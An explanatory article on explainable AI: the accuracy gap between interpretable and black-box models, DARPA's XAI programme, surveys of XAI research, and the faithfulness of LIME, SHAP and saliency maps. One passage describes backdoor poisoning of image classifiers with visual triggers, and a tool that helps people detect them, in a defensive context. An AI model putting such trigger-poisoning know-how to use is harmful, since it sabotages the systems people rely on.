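# Explainable AI and the performance gap between interpretable and black-box models

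## What is the performance gap between interpretable and black-box models?

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a system gives the output it does. Some researchers take a trained black-box model, which nobody can read, such as a large neural network, and use a separate method to explain its output. Others build interpretable models, which a person can read directly. Many people in the field believe that interpretable models predict less well than black-box models or need more computing to predict as well. The performance gap is the difference in accuracy, or in the computing needed for equal accuracy, between the best interpretable model and the best black-box model on the same task.

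### One loan, two models

Lending shows the difference well because lenders have to tell people why they turned them down, and the credit-scoring company FICO released real loan data for a public competition in explainable machine learning. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 10,000 applications from homeowners for a line of credit, with 23 facts about each applicant. The task is to predict whether the applicant fell 90 days or more behind on payments in the two years after the account opened.

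Suppose a lender decided such applications with five rules, reading from the top and stopping at the first one that fits:

1. If the applicant was 90 days late on any debt in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the outside credit score is 81 or higher, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debts exceed 75% of the applicant's credit limits, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if the average account is under 48 months old and the applicant made more than two credit applications in the past six months, refuse.
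5. Otherwise, if the outside credit score is below 64, refuse.

Anyone to whom no rule applies gets the loan. For example, rule 4 rejects an applicant with no late payments, a score of 70, debts at 40% of her limits, accounts averaging 36 months old and three recent credit applications. She can check whether all three applications were hers, and work out that with two she would have passed rules 4 and 5 and got the loan. A regulator can confirm that her postcode played no part, because no rule uses it. Everyone can read rule 4, but judging whether it is a good rule takes repayment records.

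*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes a model with only two rules, learned from the FICO data, that predicts repayment with 71% accuracy. One rule approves anyone with low debt and no credit inquiries in the past two years. The model allows only nine reasons for a decision, two for approving and seven for refusing.

A neural network could take in the same 23 facts. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats this layer after layer. *TIP* (2017), a paper on measuring interpretability, describes a network built for a manufacturing task, with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A network of that shape fed with the loan data would hold about 4.2 million weights. Even if the lender printed out every weight, nobody could find the reason for the refusal by reading them.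 The applicant's three credit applications feed into all 1,024 units of the first layer, where they are mixed with 22 other facts, and four more layers mix the results again. She could still ask for a second run with two applications instead of three, and see whether the answer changed.

### What the words mean

The rule list is an interpretable model, meaning that its designers constrained its decision logic so that a person can follow it. The constraint varies by field, and Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no single definition of interpretability can serve every use. For tabular data, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few rules or terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. It can also be monotonicity, which for a loan means that the estimated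 risk must never fall when a risk factor rises. Rudin treats interpretability as a matter of degree, from models that show how all their variables act together to models with only a light constraint on their form.

A black-box model has decision logic that people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The neural network above is too complex, while COMPAS, a commercial score that the US justice system uses in bail and parole decisions, is secret. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from more than 130 factors, and Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The performance gap concerns complexity rather than secrecy, because publishing a formula does not make its predictions worse.

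A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. The notices that credit agencies attach to their scores are an everyday example, and Chen and colleagues point out that these notices can clash. A customer may receive one notice that lists low credit use as a strength and another that lists having fewer than five open accounts as a risk. The customer cannot tell whether to borrow more or less, and the formula that would settle the question is proprietary.

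Researchers define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for black boxes with a second model attached. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses "interpretability" for both readable models and after-the-fact explanations. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) takes no position on whether the two words differ. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the field, collects hybrid terms such as "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations". Two papers that disagree about how much explainability reduces performance may therefore mean different things by "explainability".

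### The measures

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid. A coin toss scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. On the FICO data, *TIP* reports 73.4% accuracy and an AUC of 80.1% for boosted trees, a black-box method that adds up many small decision trees. A single decision tree, which is a branching set of yes-or-no questions, reached 71.1% accuracy and an AUC of 76.8%. The measured accuracy gap is 2.3 points, so the single tree makes 23 more mistakes per thousand applicants.

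Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it such as weights, using past cases. It does this by reducing the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, to which designers can add other penalties. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) adds a penalty for the number of rules and the number of conditions in them, so that training balances accuracy against length. The resulting model is a small neural network, but it is interpretable because each unit in its first layer translates exactly into one if-then rule.

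Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training or inference takes. The large network needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 8.4 million operations per applicant. The five-rule list needs at most six comparisons.

### DARPA's programme and its chart

Much of the argument about the gap refers back to a single picture from a military research programme. On 10 August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, invited bids for a programme on explainable AI. The invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributes the problem to AI's success. Early systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were too expensive to build and broke down in the real world. The machine-learning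 methods that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning (neural networks of many layers) at one extreme and decision trees at the other.

DARPA had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on an algorithm's recommendation. It named three possible strategies: altering deep learning so that networks learned features people can understand, developing better interpretable models, and inferring an approximate, explainable model from a black box's inputs and outputs (post-hoc explanation). Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, count 11 teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. They add that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" because it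 wanted to reach human understanding through effective explanations. The programme ended in 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The picture dates from the day after the invitation, when DARPA met prospective bidders. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's slides for the meeting, plots families of learning methods by prediction accuracy and explainability. On this chart, deep learning has high accuracy and low explainability, and decision trees have the reverse. Random forests (large collections of decision trees), support vector machines and various statistical models fall in between. The methods form a downward slope, so readers would naturally conclude that every gain in explainability means some loss of accuracy.

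No data stood behind the slope. Gunning's slides label explainability "notional", and Gunning and Aha, reprinting the chart in 2019, call the whole thing a notional graph. Rudin, who reprinted it as an example of blind belief, objects that neither axis has units. She also doubts that anyone could draw it fairly, since it would mean comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018. (She credits the chart to the invitation for bids, but the six figures there show other things.)

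The explainability axis would be hard to fill in even with data. Crook and colleagues write that how easy a model is to understand depends on its size, the kind of representation it uses and the way its features interact. These vary within a family of models as well as between families. Rudin notes that older tree-building algorithms might use 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. The larger tree would be harder to understand, so decision trees as a family have no single place on the chart.

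### Three costs under one name

The chart shows only the loss of accuracy. People who say "the trade-off" may also mean more computing or human work, and the three do not rise and fall together.

In the loan example, the rule list needs far less computing than the network at inference but can need more in training. Finding the best possible short list means searching through an enormous number of candidates, and Rudin concedes that problems of this type are computationally hard in the worst case. A network avoids that search by adjusting its weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If the lender then wants post-hoc explanations of the network, producing them takes additional computing.

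Published comparisons are most likely to leave out the human work of building an interpretable model. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would make a model readable there, build meaningful features from raw records and write the constraints into the training method. Rudin writes that many organisations employ no analyst who could do this. DARPA expected to estimate the person-hours behind each team's model and discouraged bidders from relying on large amounts of expert labour.

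Extra development work can also make up for a loss in accuracy. If a team spends six months improving features until its rule list is as accurate as a neural network, a table of accuracies will show no gap and omit the extra work.

### Inherent and contingent gaps

A measured gap describes the models that people have built so far. It does not settle whether a better interpretable model was there to be found. Let *B* be the accuracy of the best black-box model on a task, *R* the accuracy of the best interpretable model anyone has found, and *R\** the highest accuracy that any model meeting the interpretability constraint could reach. Then

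*B* − *R* = (*B* − *R\**) + (*R\** − *R*)

The inherent gap is *B* − *R\**, which no model that meets the constraint can close, whatever the algorithm, hardware or effort. If *R\** is at least as high as *B*, there is no inherent gap. The contingent gap is *R\** − *R*, which better algorithms, features or hardware, or more work, could close. The same split applies to compute if we compare the operations needed to reach a given accuracy instead of the accuracy itself.

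The performance gap is meaningless until the constraint on the interpretable model is stated. The best possible list of five rules will perform differently from the best possible list of fifty. With no limit on length, a list could hold a separate rule for every possible applicant and copy the network's answer each time, but nobody could read it. The constraint must also restrict which features the rules can use. Otherwise a single rule, "refuse if the network's output is above 0.5", would count as interpretable.

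Experiments provide *B* and *R*, but usually not *R\**. On the manufacturing task in *TIP*, the large network reached 91.2% accuracy and an ordinary decision tree 74.3%, a gap of 16.9 points. Training the tree differently raised its accuracy to 77.1%. If the new tree is as readable as the old one, at least 2.8 points of the gap were contingent. The other 14.1 points could be of either kind. Rudin observes that when an algorithm does not search for the best model its constraint allows, it is difficult to tell whether a poor result is due to the algorithm or the constraint. Determining *R\** requires a proof, or a search that is guaranteed to find the best model the constraint allows.

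Crook and colleagues state the trade-off as a claim about some real-world tasks, for which raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. The claim is that these tasks have an inherent gap, but it leaves open how many such tasks there are. Claims in the public argument are usually less qualified. One side holds that the trade-off is general because the methods that predict best are the hardest to understand, so anyone who wants an interpretable model must give up some performance. The other side holds that the trade-off is a myth and that, with enough skill and effort, people can build an interpretable model that performs as well as the black box, at least for the high-stakes decisions where they most need one.

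## Why have hundreds of explainable AI papers changed so little in practice?

If post-hoc explanations reliably showed what a black-box model was doing, the performance gap would matter much less, because anyone who needed reasons could keep the more accurate model and explain it afterwards. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on explainable AI, but there is little sign that their methods have changed how people build, check or use models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, make this complaint in detail in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They write that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them, and they support their case with a survey of papers and a survey of people who have used the methods.

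### What the papers contain

For the first survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of 2023–2024 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers that were mainly about something else and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of the remaining 617 claimed to do. They did not use it to assess how well the papers did those things.

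The main contribution of 77% of the papers was a new method. Only 11% formally defined the explainability they were after. About 20% emphasised theory, but usually on side issues. Experiments on faithfulness were included in 56% of the papers, and studies with human users in 11%. The most common topic, at 31%, was explanation through concepts. This includes sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

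To check the model's reading, the authors themselves answered 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). That is only about one check for each of the 20 questions, and with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Agreement is also easy to get on rare features. A model that answered "no" to every question about user studies would be right for about 89% of papers. The gap between 77% and 11% is large enough to remain even if the model made a good deal of errors, but differences of a few points between topics mean little.

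Two other results complicate the argument. By their own description, half of the papers were mainly about models interpretable by construction, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. The argument is aimed at post-hoc methods, but the shortage of definitions and user studies may be just as bad among people who build interpretable models. Also, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance. Researchers ran these experiments on their own methods, so the results do not show whether anyone else adopted the methods.

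### How many papers test explanations on people

Two other teams have counted how many papers test their explanations on people, and their results differ widely. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched paper titles from twelve conferences and read the results by hand. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 22% included a user study. Just under a quarter of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers, used experts in the field the method was meant for. A third of the papers offered only a few examples that looked reasonable as evidence. Nauta and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because a bad model may have an accurate explanation that looks odd or a false one that looks sensible.

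For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They then searched these for phrases about testing with people and read the 253 papers that matched. Of those, 128 included a human evaluation, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

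| Count | Papers counted | How the researchers found human tests | Share with a human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | People read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, three conferences, 2023–2024 | A language model read each paper | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with matching words in the title or abstract, about a decade | Phrase search, then people read the 253 matches | 0.7% |

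The lowest figure is low largely because of the phrase search. A paper reached the final 253 only if its title or abstract had a word such as "user" or "human" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". Because "study" was not on the list, the search would miss a paper whose abstract announced a "user study" unless it also used one of the other phrases. It would also miss a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The denominator is also much broader, because it includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user test.

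The 0.7% figure is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria are imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would put the share at only 7%. For the true share to match the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found, the search by Suh and colleagues must have missed about 30 papers for every one it caught. More likely, the search missed many papers and tests are also less common in the wider literature than at the leading conferences.

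The mix of conferences, rather than a decline over time, could explain the difference between the other two figures, 22% and 11%. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to smaller samples from a vision conference and a language conference in 2025, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of papers. Most likely, between a tenth and a fifth of explainability papers at leading conferences test on people, and that share has not risen much. Nauta and colleagues found that it stayed near 20% in the later years of their sample, while other kinds of measurement became more common.

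Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. People's approval of an explanation doesn't reliably show whether it helps them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a test on matching papers to reviewers in which most participants found the explanations helpful but made worse decisions with them.

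### What users of the methods report

The second survey, described in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), grew out of "XAI in action", a 2023 workshop that Srinivas and several colleagues organised to showcase real applications of explainable AI. He calls the workshop a success, but the organisers were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. They wondered whether successful uses were hidden inside companies or in other academic fields, so they asked people who had used explanations to describe a recent project.

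Moshkovitz and colleagues base their main results on 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 24 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about what companies do not disclose.

The answers suggest that practice is rather improvised. Feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the output, was the most popular approach, with 24 people using 16 different techniques. Eighteen people had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Thirteen had trouble fitting the methods into their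 existing work.

Yet 15 people, again 44.1%, said that explanations had helped them significantly, and another 11 said moderately. Only one said they had not helped at all. The authors admit that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The two groups of 15 may not be the same people, but when so many users cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were right.

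A separate group of nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven said these models had helped significantly, and two said moderately. None complained of a lack of computing power or data, whereas ten of the 34 did. These results are consistent with the idea that reading a model directly saves people the work of checking an explanation against it, but nine volunteers are too few to draw firm conclusions.

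The intended readers were most often other machine-learning researchers and practitioners (21 of 34), followed by experts in other fields (17) and the general public (10). Only three people were trying to comply with regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues rely on earlier work for the broader claim that explanations have had little effect on developers, experts and decision-makers. This work includes a 2020 study of explanations in deployed systems by Bhatt and colleagues. They also cite a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the research lower priority. Neither of their own surveys measures how many deployed systems use explanations or what effect those explanations have. The evidence for "little change in practice" is therefore mostly testimony and the small number of applications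 researchers have found.

### Methods before definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues think researchers built methods before agreeing on what an explanation was for or how to judge its quality, so their results do not add up to progress.

Feature attribution, for example, has no agreed formal definition. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points of risk for each recent credit application, and an applicant has made three. Her applications added 12 points compared with someone who made none, but only 4 compared with an average applicant who made two. Both figures are correct for their own comparison. If one team publishes a method that gives 12 and another publishes a method that gives 4, no experiment can show which is better until somebody decides which comparison matters, so the second paper adds another method to choose from without improving on the first.

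Tests of faithfulness do not resolve this, because they measure different things. One test scrambles the model's weights and checks that the explanation changes. Another alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how the output changes, and a third retrains the model without those inputs. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about it. Many methods also have settings with no clear meaning. LIME, for example, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs, but the user has to decide how similar they should be. Nine of the 34 respondents said they were unsure how to choose such settings.

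Even a correct explanation may not help anyone act. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist has already found the lesion and needs help with the diagnosis. A doctor may also learn from an explanation that a model ignores a safety rule but have no power to retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify who will use an explanation, what that person can change, and how the correction gets back into the model.

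Some researchers present counterfactual explanations as a better-defined approach. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. For example, a lender might have approved a loan if the applicant had made two credit applications instead of three. Anyone can check whether the change works and whether a smaller one would do. A counterfactual can still be useless, for instance if the applicant would have to be younger.

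Counterfactuals are well defined, but nine of the 34 survey respondents had used them, while 24 had used feature attribution. If unclear definitions were the main thing holding explanations back, counterfactuals should have been more popular. Ease of use and habit may affect adoption more than definitions do. Better definitions might still make the methods more useful to the people who adopt them, but the survey did not test this.

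Engineers discovered network designs and training methods for deep learning that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. This is a counterexample to the idea that definitions and theory should come first. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning always had a clear measure of success. Researchers could tell which methods to keep by whether predictions became more accurate on shared benchmarks. Explainable AI has no comparable score, and Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more methods to add to the confusion. Srinivas hopes the field can find its own version of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that let computer-vision researchers agree on what counted as progress.

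This reply is convincing for methods that promise "understanding" or "trust", which no benchmark measures. It is less convincing for methods with a narrow job, such as finding a flaw planted in a model, because researchers can count how many flaws people find with and without the explanation. A shared task of that kind could guide research before anyone agrees on a general definition. The authors leave some room for this, since they do not want researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt work on models' internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding.

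### What DARPA's programme achieved

DARPA's programme tested extensively with people. Gunning and colleagues count about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the tasks on their own, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

DARPA had planned for every team in the programme to test its system on one of two common problems. It dropped that plan because it expected to learn more from a variety of problems. This let teams explore more widely, but their results could no longer be compared directly. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

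Gunning and colleagues, who managed or evaluated the programme, credit it with stimulating research, producing new techniques and collecting its code and papers in a public toolkit. They found no universal solution, since a doctor needs to explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to a patient. They also called for established measures of whether an explanation works, which Moshkovitz and colleagues were still asking for five years later.

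One of the teams reported more bluntly, in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), that many agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain. The team also found that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and often held on to them.

### Where explanations have helped

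The programme also produced some of the better evidence that explanations can be useful. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the official who took over the programme in 2019, describes Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley. For each of an image classifier's likely answers, Guided Zoom compares the parts of the image behind that answer with the evidence the classifier learned to use in training. If they do not match, it can change the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

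Gunning and colleagues take results from the programme as evidence that explainability can improve performance, though not always. But Guided Zoom does not narrow the gap between interpretable and black-box models, because its classifier is still a black box, and making it more accurate raises the accuracy that an interpretable model has to match.

Explanations have also helped people find sabotage. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier during training so that it makes mistakes whenever a particular trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in a picture. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that generates altered images showing what the trigger might look like, so a person can test likely triggers and confirm the attack. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems working alone. The researchers also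 found that an attack does not need the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit the same weakness.

Examples from outside the programme are harder to find. Srinivas's favourite paper from the 2023 workshop, one of only a few he says stood out, used explanations to improve the manufacture of solar cells. People could judge the benefit by the solar cells rather than by the explanation itself, just as they could count correct labels with Guided Zoom and attacks found with the poisoned classifiers.

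A medical example from DARPA's programme is more ambiguous. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar scans, chosen to teach them how the algorithm decides. According to Turek, the radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Their understanding of the algorithm could help them notice when it was likely to be wrong, but the result does not show that they diagnosed patients better.

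## Do explanations added after training describe what the model does?

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used feature attribution methods. Both change a model's input, measure how the output changes, and use the results to give each feature a number. Whether those numbers describe the model depends on how each method changes the input and how it calculates the numbers from the outputs.

### How LIME explains one prediction

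Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single prediction by any model without looking inside it. Suppose a classifier reads a post from an online discussion group and decides that it is about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME then does the following:

1. It lists the words in the post and treats each as a switch that can be on or off.
2. It makes many altered copies, for example 5,000, by deleting random sets of words.
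3. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It weights each copy by exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and *σ* is a width that the user chooses. Copies close to the original count most.
5. It picks a handful of words and fits a weighted sum that predicts the recorded probabilities as closely as possible. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

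For a picture, the switches are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which anyone could confirm by counting words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

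Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. LIME is only meant to match the model near one input, and it can fail even there. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off will not reveal the reason. If the model's output curves sharply close to the input, no weighted sum will fit. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies of the input and showing it to the user. The explanation also depends on chance, because two runs can draw different copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitting.

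### What a Shapley attribution measures

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. They add the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. Because a feature's effect can depend on when it is added, they average its effect over every possible order.

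Suppose a lender's network, network A, predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical applicant with low debt and no recent credit applications. It predicts 20% if only the debt is high, 14% if the applicant has only made three recent applications, and 40% if both are true. An applicant with both features can reach 40% in two ways:

- If we add the debt first, it raises the risk by 10 points, and the applications then raise it by 20.
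- If we add the applications first, they raise the risk by 4 points, and the debt then raises it by 26.

The debt has a Shapley value of (10 + 26)/2 = 18 points, and the applications have a value of (20 + 4)/2 = 12. These add up to the 30-point difference between the typical applicant and this one.

With *M* features, the attribution of feature *i* is the sum, over every set *S* of the other features, of

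|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. With two features, both weights are one half. Actual SHAP software usually replaces the missing features with values from many comparison cases and averages the results, instead of using one typical applicant.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee this. But the theorem leaves open whether numbers with these properties answer the question a person has. The applicant probably wants to know what would happen if she had no recent applications,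 and for that the Shapley value can be badly misleading. Compare network A with another network, B:

| Applicant | Risk in network A | Risk in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no applications | 10% | 10% |
| High debt only | 20% | 44% |
| Three applications only | 14% | 38% |
| High debt and three applications | 40% | 40% |
| **Shapley value of the debt** | 18 points | 18 points |
| **Shapley value of the applications** | 12 points | 12 points |
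| **Effect of removing the applications** | 20 points lower | 4 points higher |

The attributions for networks A and B are identical and correctly calculated, but if an applicant waits for her applications to drop off her record, her predicted risk halves in network A and rises slightly in network B.

The attributions leave out how the two features interact. In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg on a method that restores this information by adding terms for pairs of features, then for groups of three, and so on. The explanation matches the model exactly when the groups are as large as the largest interaction in the model. The two networks each need only one extra term, which is +16 points in A and −32 in B. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so an exact explanation of a large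 network would be too long to read.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin makes a more general argument for the same conclusion. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce the black box's behaviour in a form people can read.
2. If it reproduced that behaviour perfectly, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
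3. The black box would then have been interpretable, which contradicts the starting assumption.
4. A readable explanation must therefore differ from the black box for some inputs.
5. Users do not know which inputs those are, so they cannot trust the explanation for any particular one, and they cannot trust the black box on the strength of it.

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, she points out, is wrong 10% of the time.

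Steps 1 to 4 work for an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations have a narrower purpose and can leave out nearly everything about the model without being wrong. A counterfactual, for example, may be exactly true for the loan applicant who receives it, even though it is far simpler than the network and nobody could use it to decide anyone else's loan.

Step 5 is also open to challenge if users can find out where an explanation fails. LIME's fit score is meant to help users spot predictions that it explains poorly. But the score measures only how well the weighted sum matches the model on LIME's own altered copies, which may be quite unlike the cases the user cares about.

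Rudin also objects that a second model, built to explain a black box, can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both, so an explanation based on race could predict their answers quite accurately. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica wrongly accused COMPAS of depending on race after fitting a linear model to COMPAS scores and finding that race mattered in the linear model.

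Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends". That concedes much of the reply, because a trend can be true and useful even if it doesn't describe the computation. But what people conclude from it still matters. In Rudin's example, two heatmaps of the same photograph look essentially the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Each may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, but a person who sees only the husky map will think it explains why the network assigned that label. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that summaries often lose some fidelity in order to be more usable, and think the task should determine whether that is acceptable. So the argument does not show that every explanation misleads, and researchers can test whether the common methods support the conclusions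 people draw from them.

### Heatmaps of a network with random weights

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels it credits with the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until all the weights were random. At each stage they redrew the map and compared it with the original.

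Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM applies a similar idea to a late layer of the network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same in every network and dataset, however many layers the researchers scrambled. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. The signs of its values, which distinguish pixels that count for a label from those that count against it, lost all relation to the original almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been scrambled.

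Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the network could only memorise them. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any model, produces very similar images. A person who judges the map by eye may recognise the object in it and wrongly assume that the network did too.

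*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened part of this result. It found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, as did plain gradients. A method can therefore fail the 2018 test because of the images used. Passing is weak evidence too, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier.

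### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

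Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. They trained a neural network to imitate COMPAS's risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put less than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. Results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP both scored patches of pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, both scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

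Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that LIME and SHAP make different assumptions, so they should be expected to differ even when both are faithful to the model. Explanations for two similar people may also differ because the model treats them differently.

Practitioners need to know which explanation answers their question, but most had no good way to decide when Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes avoiding the choice by training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That might make a model easier to explain, but two methods that agree can both be unsuited to the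 question.

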